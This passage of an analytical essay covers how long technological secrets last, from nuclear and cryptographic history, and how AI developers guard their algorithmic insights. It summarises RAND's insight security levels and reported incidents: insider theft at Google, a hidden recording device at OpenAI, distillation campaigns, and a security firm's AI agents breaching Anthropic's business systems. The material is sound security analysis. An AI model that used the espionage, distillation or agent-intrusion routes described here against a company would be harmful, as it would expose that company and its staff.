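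Hirsch and Mathews suspected that Soviet scientists learned the idea from the fallout of the 1952 test. A good laboratory could have told from the mixture of isotopes that something had strongly compressed the fuel, which Bethe called "the key to the whole business". Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Soviet scientists had probably learned it this way, and he thought they would then have needed about three years to build a bomb. Documents that came out after the Soviet collapse are evidence against this account. Holloway says that Soviet leaders weren't even sure the 1952 test had been thermonuclear. Soviet aircraft did collect debris from American tests in 1954, but the scientists didn't work out the design from it.

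No documents support a third theory, that another spy passed on the secret in 1954. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, conclude from the archives that the idea grew out of an earlier Soviet bomb made of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Ordinary explosives couldn't compress the layers enough, so its designers thought of using an atomic bomb instead. Even after they had their own design, they weren't sure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that Sakharov later became a famous dissident, and the Russian security services would gladly have taken the credit from him if they could.

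Gorelik thinks Sakharov found the idea independently, and that Zeldovich then recognised what he himself had missed in Fuchs's report and added some details. The evidence is circumstantial, but most of it now suggests that Soviet scientists rediscovered the idea, helped by knowing that the United States was working on the same problem.

Bethe had not expected that. He had written that the American design came from a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. A leading AI developer that thinks the same way about its own breakthrough could easily overestimate how long rivals will need to find it.

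Other countries followed by different routes. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had given them because it wanted their opinion. Britain had its first fully successful test in November 1957. China tested the principle on December 28, 1966, only two years and two months after its first atomic bomb, as Zhang (2024) recounts in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*. Bethe admitted that he could not explain this speed. Earlier in the programme, Chinese physicists had desperately searched foreign newspapers for details.

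France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, more than four years before China, but didn't test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968. Pierre Billaud, a physicist on the French project, later recounted that a colleague had proposed the right idea in the spring of 1967, but that the laboratory didn't know which of its ideas was right until September, when a hint from a British official confirmed it.

### Two secrets from cryptography

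A new idea in cryptography needs no mines or reactors. Anyone with the right training could have it at a desk.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal paper that this was unnecessary in principle. In November 1973 a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, found a practical way to avoid sharing a key beforehand, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Early in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a second method, which lets two people agree on a key in public. GCHQ told only its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA).

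Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the principle in November 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks. Their version, RSA, later protected much of the traffic on the internet. GCHQ disclosed its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

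GCHQ kept its people quiet for almost 28 years, about as well as any organization could. But outsiders rediscovered Ellis's principle in less than seven years, Cocks's method in about three and a half, and Williamson's in less than three. The only effect of keeping the secret for another 20 years was that the outsiders got the credit.

The other secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard in 1977. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then uses patterns in the differences between the results to help work out the key. The designers chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack. The NSA already knew the method, and IBM kept it secret after discussions with the agency.

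Eli Biham and Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990. They noticed that the American standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in the company's research journal that this was deliberate. He wrote that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the attack and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

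This idea stayed secret for about 16 years, although the government had published the cipher in full. Outside experts studied the tables for years without working out the idea behind them, and some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness there. The case is good evidence that a compact secret can last, but the field had very few outside researchers at the time. Shamir helped rediscover both secrets, which gives some idea of how few people were looking.

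### How long the ideas lasted

The intervals look like this if one counts from the time the leader had the idea to the time a rival or outsider had it:

| Idea | Leader | Rival or outsider | Interval | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implosion bomb | Summer 1944 | By June 1945 | Under a year | Spies |
| Hydrogen bomb (Soviet Union) | Early 1951 | Spring 1954 | About 3 years | Probably rediscovery |
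| Public-key encryption, principle | January 1970 | 1976 | 6 to 7 years | Rediscovery |
| Public-key encryption, factoring method | November 1973 | 1977 | About 3½ years | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years | Rediscovery |

Only the implosion bomb clearly leaked. The other secrets probably lasted until somebody else had the same idea, so better security would not have kept them secret any longer. "Months to a few years" describes three of the five intervals well, but it is too short for the principle of public-key encryption and much too short for differential cryptanalysis.

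The ideas in the table are all fairly easy to explain to an expert, so compactness can't explain the spread. The number of able people working near the idea probably matters more, and it can change suddenly. The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for six years, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races. Then chemists in Berlin discovered fission, and physicists in several countries soon saw that an explosive chain reaction might be possible. In Britain in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium. Zeldovich and a colleague, Yulii Khariton, started from a paper Peierls had published and reached a figure of 10 kilograms in the Soviet Union in 1941.

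These cases are not a fair sample, because historians can study a secret only once it has come out. If GCHQ had said nothing in 1997, public-key encryption would look like an ordinary academic discovery. If governments had made 20 such discoveries since the war and still kept 15 of them secret, an outside historian would know only about the five that came out, and might conclude that secrets never last.

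The best spies also leave no record, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Several sources inside the Manhattan Project are still known only by code names. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents about the project at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never learned the person's identity.

Famous secrets tend to be important ones, which rivals try hardest to get. An AI breakthrough would also be important, so the famous cases may be the right comparison. But they don't show how often a well-guarded idea stays secret for ten years, only that one can, and that a secret can also be lost before the leader has finished building the technology that uses it.

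### Where AI differs

The Soviet Union needed years to produce material for a bomb. A leading AI company's closest competitors already have data centres and engineers, and could start using a new idea as soon as they understood it. The four years that the atomic bomb took is therefore much too long an estimate for them. It is a better estimate for a developer that is short of chips, for instance because of export controls. Such a developer would gain most from ideas that reduce the need for chips, just as the Soviet Union gained from an idea that let it use low-grade ore.

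Stolen ideas are also easier to check in AI than they were in the Soviet bomb project. Its scientists feared execution if their first test failed, and they verified everything before building it. An AI company can test many training methods within days, each in a small experiment, so it doesn't have to trust the spy. However, small experiments can't confirm methods whose benefits appear only at large scale.

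The United States had one serious rival in 1945. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) names six companies that a government AI project would have to compete with for engineers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba. More rivals make early rediscovery more likely, even if none is especially good. If five rivals work independently and each has a 20% chance of finding an idea in a given year, there is a 67% chance that at least one will find it that year.

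AI engineers can openly join a competitor and take their tacit knowledge with them, whereas a Los Alamos physicist couldn't resign and take a better-paid job in Moscow. A few Soviet agents did reach Moscow in person, but Soviet officials didn't trust them enough to make full use of them. A wartime government could also ask more of its scientists. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top AI engineers who were ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go and work at a startup instead.

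Los Alamos also sold no product that rivals could study. The nearest equivalent was fallout, which foreign laboratories could analyse after every atmospheric test.

AI spies might also have different motives. The atomic spies acted mostly out of conviction, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that money may matter more in private companies, where the penalties for spying are lower. Nationalism and a belief in open-source software are other possible motives. The essay also argues that spying matters less if progress comes mainly from building larger systems with known methods, because then there is no equivalent of the implosion design to steal.

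A company might improve its chances of keeping a secret by telling far fewer people than Groves did. If one employee in a thousand were a spy, roughly the upper limit for the Manhattan Project, a company of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of employing at least one. A group of 50 chosen at random would have a 5% chance of including one. But a company can't choose at random, because it has to tell the people who do the work. At Los Alamos, those people included Fuchs, who had a large part in developing the implosion bomb.

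## What security experts think can be protected

Security specialists have worked out in some detail what an AI company would have to do to keep its ideas from a determined foreign government. They generally expect that the company would need government help and that some of its researchers would have to accept restrictions at least as strict as those at wartime Los Alamos. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the fullest study at RAND in July 2026.

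They gathered much of their evidence at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. Participants judged, for each route an idea might escape by, whether attackers with given resources could use it and whether defences could stop it. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to see which proposed protections were too weak and which were stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature for real cases and asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

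Most of the participants worked in security. Three specialized in human spying, but only one had a background in AI research and only one in AI safety. The panel therefore knew a lot about how people steal secrets, but probably less about how much a research team slows down when its members can't talk freely.

### Which ideas are hardest to guard

An insight is harder to protect if it is short, if many employees need it for their work, if it exists in many places or if outsiders can detect it from the finished product. An insight may be easy to guard in one respect and hard in another. For example, a system for running models cheaply may require so much code that nobody could memorise it, but all the engineers who maintain the service need access to it.

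Many insights also exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. A spy who can't get into the code can steal the document or befriend one of the developers, so a company has to protect every form of the recipe to keep it secret. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match specific defences to kinds of insight.

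They also conclude that valuable insights don't seem to be any easier to defend than minor ones. They base this judgement on examples such as the transformer and offer no statistical test of it. A company planning its security knows which files contain its model weights, but it can't count on its best ideas being the long, complicated ones that are hard to steal.

How much protection an idea deserves depends partly on how long competitors would take to find it. If they will find it within weeks, it isn't worth moving a team into a windowless building to protect it. But a company has to estimate that time in advance, and it may overestimate, as Hans Bethe did with the hydrogen bomb.

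### How ideas get out

The RAND study lists 44 ways to steal a developer's ideas, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting out-of-date software to an armed break-in. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 study on protecting model weights. The other six are specific to ideas, and most involve someone hearing or seeing something. They include former employees, hidden microphones, cameras pointed at windows, people reading over a researcher's shoulder and strangers who draw an employee out in conversation. Any of these could reveal a key equation or a few lines of code.

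Participants consistently named human sources as their top concern. Spies can bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or train one of their own people to apply for a job. Researchers may also give an idea away unintentionally, for example at a conference dinner, because they are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer considers confidential.

Even the weakest attackers in the study, amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, can look for exposed passwords and badly configured systems, trick employees into letting them in, talk to former staff, or tamper with the free software that AI developers build on. These attacks work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so a company can make a lot of progress against them with ordinary good security practice.

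AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest part of a secret method to a programmer who isn't allowed to see it. If AI agents come to do most of the research, fewer people will need to know the key ideas. But an agent with broad access will be able to see them too, and someone may be able to extract them from it.

The ratings don't measure how long a secret would last, because an expert who marks a route as feasible hasn't estimated how often anyone will try it or how soon they will succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate the yearly probability of a leak or the expected time until one, and they treat the likelihood of independent rediscovery as out of scope.

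The ratings are also dated, because hacking now takes fewer skilled people than it did in May 2025. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights and co-wrote the one on insights, warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models would make attackers with modest resources increasingly capable. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release because tests had shown a large improvement in its hacking ability. An attacker with $10,000 and a model like that could probably do some things that the experts assumed would take a much larger budget.

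### From ISL1 to ISL5

The study defines five insight security levels (ISLs) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
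| ISL4 | Leading intelligence agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| ISL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company that has found a cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the method performs with different kinds of data so her team can decide what to prioritise.

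If the company has no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages and checks identities more carefully, but any employee can still open the recipe file. At ISL2 Dr. Chen has to ask her manager, and the training team sends her a summary of what she needs, but the company relies only on habit and the managers' judgement to keep the rest from her.

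At ISL3 the company divides its secrets into formal compartments with code names. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter, and software controls who can open or copy the files. For example, if a member of the training team sends a colleague in another compartment a summary that leaves out the techniques, monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything between those two compartments before. The company also bans personal devices and USB drives, screens new employees and watches for unusual behaviour on its systems. Defence contractors already work roughly this way, so according to the study, an AI company could do it and still look much like a normal business.

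At ISL4 the restrictions extend to employees' private lives. Staff must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. They leave their phones outside, work without Wi-Fi and are searched when they leave. Two people must approve Dr. Chen's summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The company may also plant slightly altered versions of its recipes so that it can tell who leaked one.

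Under ISL5, the most sensitive teams would work in isolated buildings, shielded so that nobody outside could pick up signals from the equipment, on networks with no outside connection. They couldn't work from home or discuss the ideas anywhere else. The company would restrict their travel and might require them to live on site. Everyone with access would need a security clearance or an equivalent check, and nobody could work in two of the top compartments at once. The company would buy equipment for different compartments from different suppliers, so that one tampered batch couldn't expose them all. These rules would apply even if an important system had broken down.

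At this level, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on training. She sends her question through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. The study doesn't estimate how long this would take, but a question Dr. Chen could once have settled with a chat message now requires at least four other people, and she can't easily ask a follow-up.

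Los Alamos also had guards, passes, on-site housing and travel limits, but its scientists met weekly to discuss the project, which ISL5 would forbid. ISL5 would probably have kept out Klaus Fuchs, who came from Britain, because it limits access to people cleared by a single country. It would have kept out Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were Americans, only if the vetting had uncovered their sympathies.

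Separate compartments would have limited what each spy could tell Moscow. But Fuchs worked on implosion, so he could have given away the most important idea even if he had been confined to his own compartment. This weakness is serious if an AI breakthrough is as compact as Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect, and less serious if it has many parts that the company can put in different compartments.

Even the upper security levels may let some attacks through. The study defines ISL5 as security that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. ISL4 should likely stop most standard operations by leading agencies, but the most capable countries can each run more than 100 of those a year. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ISL4 stops 90% of these operations and one country aims five a year at the same company. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 59% chance that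 all five fail in the first year, and only a 21% chance that the company keeps its secret for three years.

### When security costs more lead than it saves

Strict security also slows the leader's own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to reshape how a company operates, but they don't estimate how much the company would slow down. They are especially worried about the ban on anyone working in two top compartments, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

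Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would require only small groups to work in isolation, because most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the weights of the best model. This is reasonable for weights, but researchers can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. The later RAND study, which Nevo co-wrote, says that protecting insights would restrict daily work more broadly than protecting weights would. A company would also lose some of its staff to vetting. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and doubts that the American government could complete background checks on many of them.

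Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leading American company is 60 points of capability ahead of a Chinese company and 20 points ahead of another American one. All three gain 10 points a month. The Chinese company gets 6 of its 10 points from the leader's ideas. The American rival does nearly all its own research and gets only 1 point from them. The leader then adopts strict security, which slows its own work by 20% and halves the points each rival gets from the leader's ideas.

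The leader now gains 8 points a month, the Chinese company 7 and the American rival 9.5. After a year, the leader is 72 points ahead of the Chinese company, up from 60. But its lead over the American rival has shrunk from 20 points to 2, and the rival overtakes it about a month later.

Security lengthens a lead only if it slows the follower more than it slows the leader. Measures that lengthen the lead over a rival that depends on leaks can therefore shorten the lead over one that doesn't. In this example, if the government had imposed the same rules on both American companies, the American rival would have gained only 7.7 points a month, and the leader would have stayed ahead of it.

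The delay to research also depends on when a company adopts stricter rules. Aschenbrenner suggested that such rules might slow research by 10%. At that rate, a company that adopted them two years before a breakthrough would have lost 2.4 months of work by then. Greenblatt expects a company acting alone to have a lead of two to nine months, so the delay could use up a large part or all of that lead.

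Companies therefore have a reason to put off improving security. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites a former OpenAI researcher who said that OpenAI's leaders probably knew how weak their security was. He thought they expected only a light penalty for it, whereas strengthening it might make them lose the race, but he stressed that he was guessing.

Measures that would hurt productivity were among the most controversial at RAND's workshop. Participants on both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict measures would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether protecting the ideas was worth the disruption, which depends on the company and on who is trying to steal its ideas.

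They also disagreed about physical protection. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background thought they were essential for defending against a state. One of the study's historical cases supports the intelligence specialists. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers, helped renovate government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. An AI breakthrough could be worth far more than those oil revenues.

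The experts agreed much more about insiders and compartments. Nearly everyone thought insiders and spies were the main danger, and that a company should limit how many people know a whole secret.

### How secure developers are now

Recent assessments suggest that leading developers can protect their model weights against criminals, but not against a capable state that makes stealing them a priority. RAND's scale for the security of weights uses the same five kinds of attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 on that scale.

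Anthropic's statements are consistent with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the company's policy, which was meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but not states using novel attacks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's 186-page document, Anthropic still puts advanced state attackers out of scope, along with sophisticated insiders, and adds that no leading developer can currently stop them. This admission is good evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

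Ideas are probably less secure than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an ISL1 version of Dr. Chen's company, where any employee can read any secret, and label it "current best practice". Elsewhere they say most leading developers may already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals mainly with sabotage of AI systems, calls the protection of algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

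Security seems to have improved a little since February 2024, when Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most companies were between levels 2 and 3. But his estimate and the newsletter's were both rough, so the difference may mean very little. In his talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish also said that level 5 might take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget.

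*America's Superintelligence Project* gives the harshest assessment. Drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists, it concluded in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers. This is compatible with level 3 security, which isn't meant to keep states out. But it is a much stronger claim than saying that China could get in, and it relies heavily on unnamed sources.

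These assessments are not fully independent. Ladish had discussed the subject with the people who wrote RAND's study of weights, and the newsletter uses RAND's scale. Nevo and two others who wrote the insight study also worked on *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey of experts. Several of its authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the paper's recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked outside reviewers to check for bias.

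Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from theft and sabotage above every technical measure. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it wrote that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and it quoted RAND's 2024 statement that security level 5 was "currently not possible".

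A group called the Security Level 5 Task Force is trying to make that level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, was published in March with contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. One of its main defences is a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This could stop a thief from copying the weights, because the file is enormous, but it can't stop an employee from remembering an idea. The draft also covers research secrets, and relies on vetting and monitoring to keep staff from revealing them. The task force isn't sure that private vetting can be good enough without government help.

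The task force wants companies to be able to reach this level of security within six months of deciding to. They would have to prepare the buildings and hardware years in advance, but could put off the most disruptive rules until they needed them, which would slow research less. But if a company waited for a breakthrough before deciding, its lead could be gone by the time the security was in place. To avoid this, it would have to recognise about half a year ahead that a breakthrough was coming, and persuade its researchers to accept the restrictions before it had happened.

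## Leaks, theft and copying recorded at AI developers

AI companies have lost information to employees, to hackers and to customers who copied what their models can do. But no one has shown, in any public case, that a leading developer obtained a key idea for building better AI from another leading developer and used it. In the best-documented theft, a Google engineer took chip designs and data-centre software.

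### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that let thousands of chips train one AI model together. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government eventually counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 2,425 of the pages contained trade secrets.

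These secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that runs thousands of chips as one supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions no model weights or methods for designing or training models. Files like these could help someone build a data centre, but they would be much less useful to a company that already has one and wants to train a better model.

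Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more. An investigator called him, got him to sign a statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case. Three weeks later Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own startup. The company searched the record of his network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one.

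Google had guards, cameras and restricted areas, logged file transfers, and limited its most sensitive information to people who needed it for their work. But Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the systems involved in the theft. Nearly all the experts at RAND's workshop wanted companies to limit how many people know a secret, but that doesn't prevent theft by someone who is allowed to know it.

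In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had pointed out at a hearing that prosecutors dated the thefts before May 2023, but their evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Accounts written before August often call the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but that conviction no longer stands.

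The theft convictions stand, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

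Nobody has shown that the files reached anyone else. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them or opened them after uploading them. Prosecutors did show that he had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and the FBI searched his home on January 6. If Google had found out a few days later, he might already have been in China with the files.

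Ding still had trouble selling what he knew. A recruiter told him that one Chinese company's technical staff thought people from Google might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google had developed most of its systems itself. A venture capital firm turned down an early pitch because it left out too many implementation details. Know-how that depends on one company's machines seems to lose much of its value elsewhere, even when the person who has it is willing to move.

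The court called his thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in its ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet they went undetected for 19 months, and Google caught him only after he had promoted his experience there on stage. This is worrying because a trained spy who told nobody would probably have gone undetected for longer.

### A recording device at OpenAI

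Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had put it there two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

Most public information about the engineer's role comes from the prosecution, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog post that summarises the Justice Department's press release, says security cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a similar device in a bag with his wallet. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in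 OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials describe an attempt to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the country.

The device's contents were encrypted, and nobody has publicly shown that a technical secret got out. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). A microphone would be of little use for stealing weights, but a few minutes of audio might have been enough to reveal a new training method. Executives may talk about strategy more than methods, but a rival could also learn a lot from hearing which project was about to get most of the company's chips.

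### Employees who change jobs

In August 2022, the chairman of a Chinese startup that had offered Ding a job asked him to tell its engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". Ding was only partly right, because a memorised trade secret is still a trade secret, though its use is hard to prove.

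Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, described the same problem to American senators in April 2026. She wrote that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads to new employers (Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). This is probably the most common way that ideas leave a company, and it leaves the least evidence.

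Companies are filing more trade-secret suits. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the rise to fierce competition for engineers and the limited legal protection otherwise available for AI methods. A patent, for instance, would require the company to publish the method.

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired its employees to get hold of its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint, because it described misconduct by the employees who left but none by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to file an amended version.

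Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes the most dramatic claims, which its title lists. These are Apple's allegations, not findings. Even if Apple proves them all, the case may be weak evidence about how ideas for training the most capable models spread, because Apple is not competing to build such models.

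To win a case like this, a company usually needs evidence such as copied files or incriminating messages. An engineer who remembers the main idea and copies nothing leaves no such evidence. Lawsuits therefore mostly involve people who took documents, and most of the ideas that departing employees take with them probably never appear in court. Lawsuits can also make the problem look worse than it is, because a company that loses staff to a competitor has reasons to sue even if it has lost no secrets.

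### Break-ins

The clearest known theft of algorithmic insights from a leading developer happened in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels. Toner says the hacker took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. It isn't known whether any of the information reached a rival, or how valuable it was. This incident is more relevant to the argument about secrecy than Ding's 14,000 pages, because messages between colleagues are likely to contain short explanations of important ideas.

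Hackers also attack developers' suppliers. In April 2026 they took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks that developers could use much of it to train advanced models. The developers' own security couldn't have protected the files, because Mercor held them. The weights of a leading model are about as large as the stolen data, so a file's size protects it only if somebody monitors how much data leaves.

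In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), the agents got in through another company's software, and Cathedral said they had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

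Neither side describes the loss of a key idea. They disagree mainly about how serious the intrusion was, which depends partly on what the internal messages contain. A competitor could use salary records to decide whom to hire and what to offer. The messages might have no technical value, or they might include a sentence of the kind that Toner describes. Anthropic said its source code was safe, but a key idea could also be in a message.

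Cathedral announced what it had done, but a hostile group with similar agents would have kept quiet, leaving Anthropic to detect the intrusion itself.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by buying access to the product and using distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The practice is often legitimate. Google makes its smaller, cheaper Gemini Flash models this way from its own larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. Companies object when competitors distil their models, and their terms of service forbid it.

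OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns by Chinese companies in the months before Toner's testimony. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. The figures depend on Anthropic's own judgements about what its customers were doing. Someone collecting training data can look much like an ordinary heavy user, so the count may include innocent use and miss some copying.

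If the average answer in the 16 million exchanges had 1,000 words, which is only a guess, the three companies would have collected 16 billion words in total, a small fraction of the trillions that leading models train on. But most of those trillions come from the internet and vary widely in quality, whereas the teacher model's answers are worked examples of the skills the student model lacks. Developers otherwise pay people to write such examples.

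Distillation can give a rival a model's skills without the method that produced them. Suppose a leading developer spends a year learning how to train a model to find errors in long computer programs. It tries a dozen ways of scoring the model's attempts, abandons ten of them, and assembles a large collection of practice programs. A rival then submits 100,000 programs of its own to the finished model, records the corrections, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

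The rival's model gets better at finding errors, but the corrections don't contain the two scoring methods that worked, the ten that failed or the collection of practice programs. So when the leader uses its method to train a larger model, the rival can't do the same. It has to wait until the larger model is on sale and start collecting corrections again.

Distillation may still reveal some of the leader's methods if the teacher model shows its reasoning, because the rival can see that the model works through a problem in steps and may guess how the leader trained it to do that. Toner also points out that a rival may be able to recreate some of a competitor's training data through distillation, which could legally count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

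Distillation helps a rival approach the capabilities of the best model on sale, so it should help much less in catching up with a model that the leader is still testing internally. This is some reassurance for a developer that wants to use its lead for safety work. However, a rival that has stolen the leader's methods can go on using them after the leader stops releasing anything.

Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind American ones. She says public information doesn't show how much it contributes, and that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of building a model, but a rival still needs its own chips, engineers and training process. She also warned the senators against focusing on distillation and neglecting other threats. Measures that block it would probably also block some legitimate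 customers, and they wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal employees.

### A disputed rumour

In the dispute over credit for OpenAI's 2026 proof about fluid flow, an idea may have reached a rival without anyone stealing a file. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the unpublished method he had developed with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen their work and says it had heard only an inaccurate rumour.

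Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says nothing he typed into it in the preceding two months could have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

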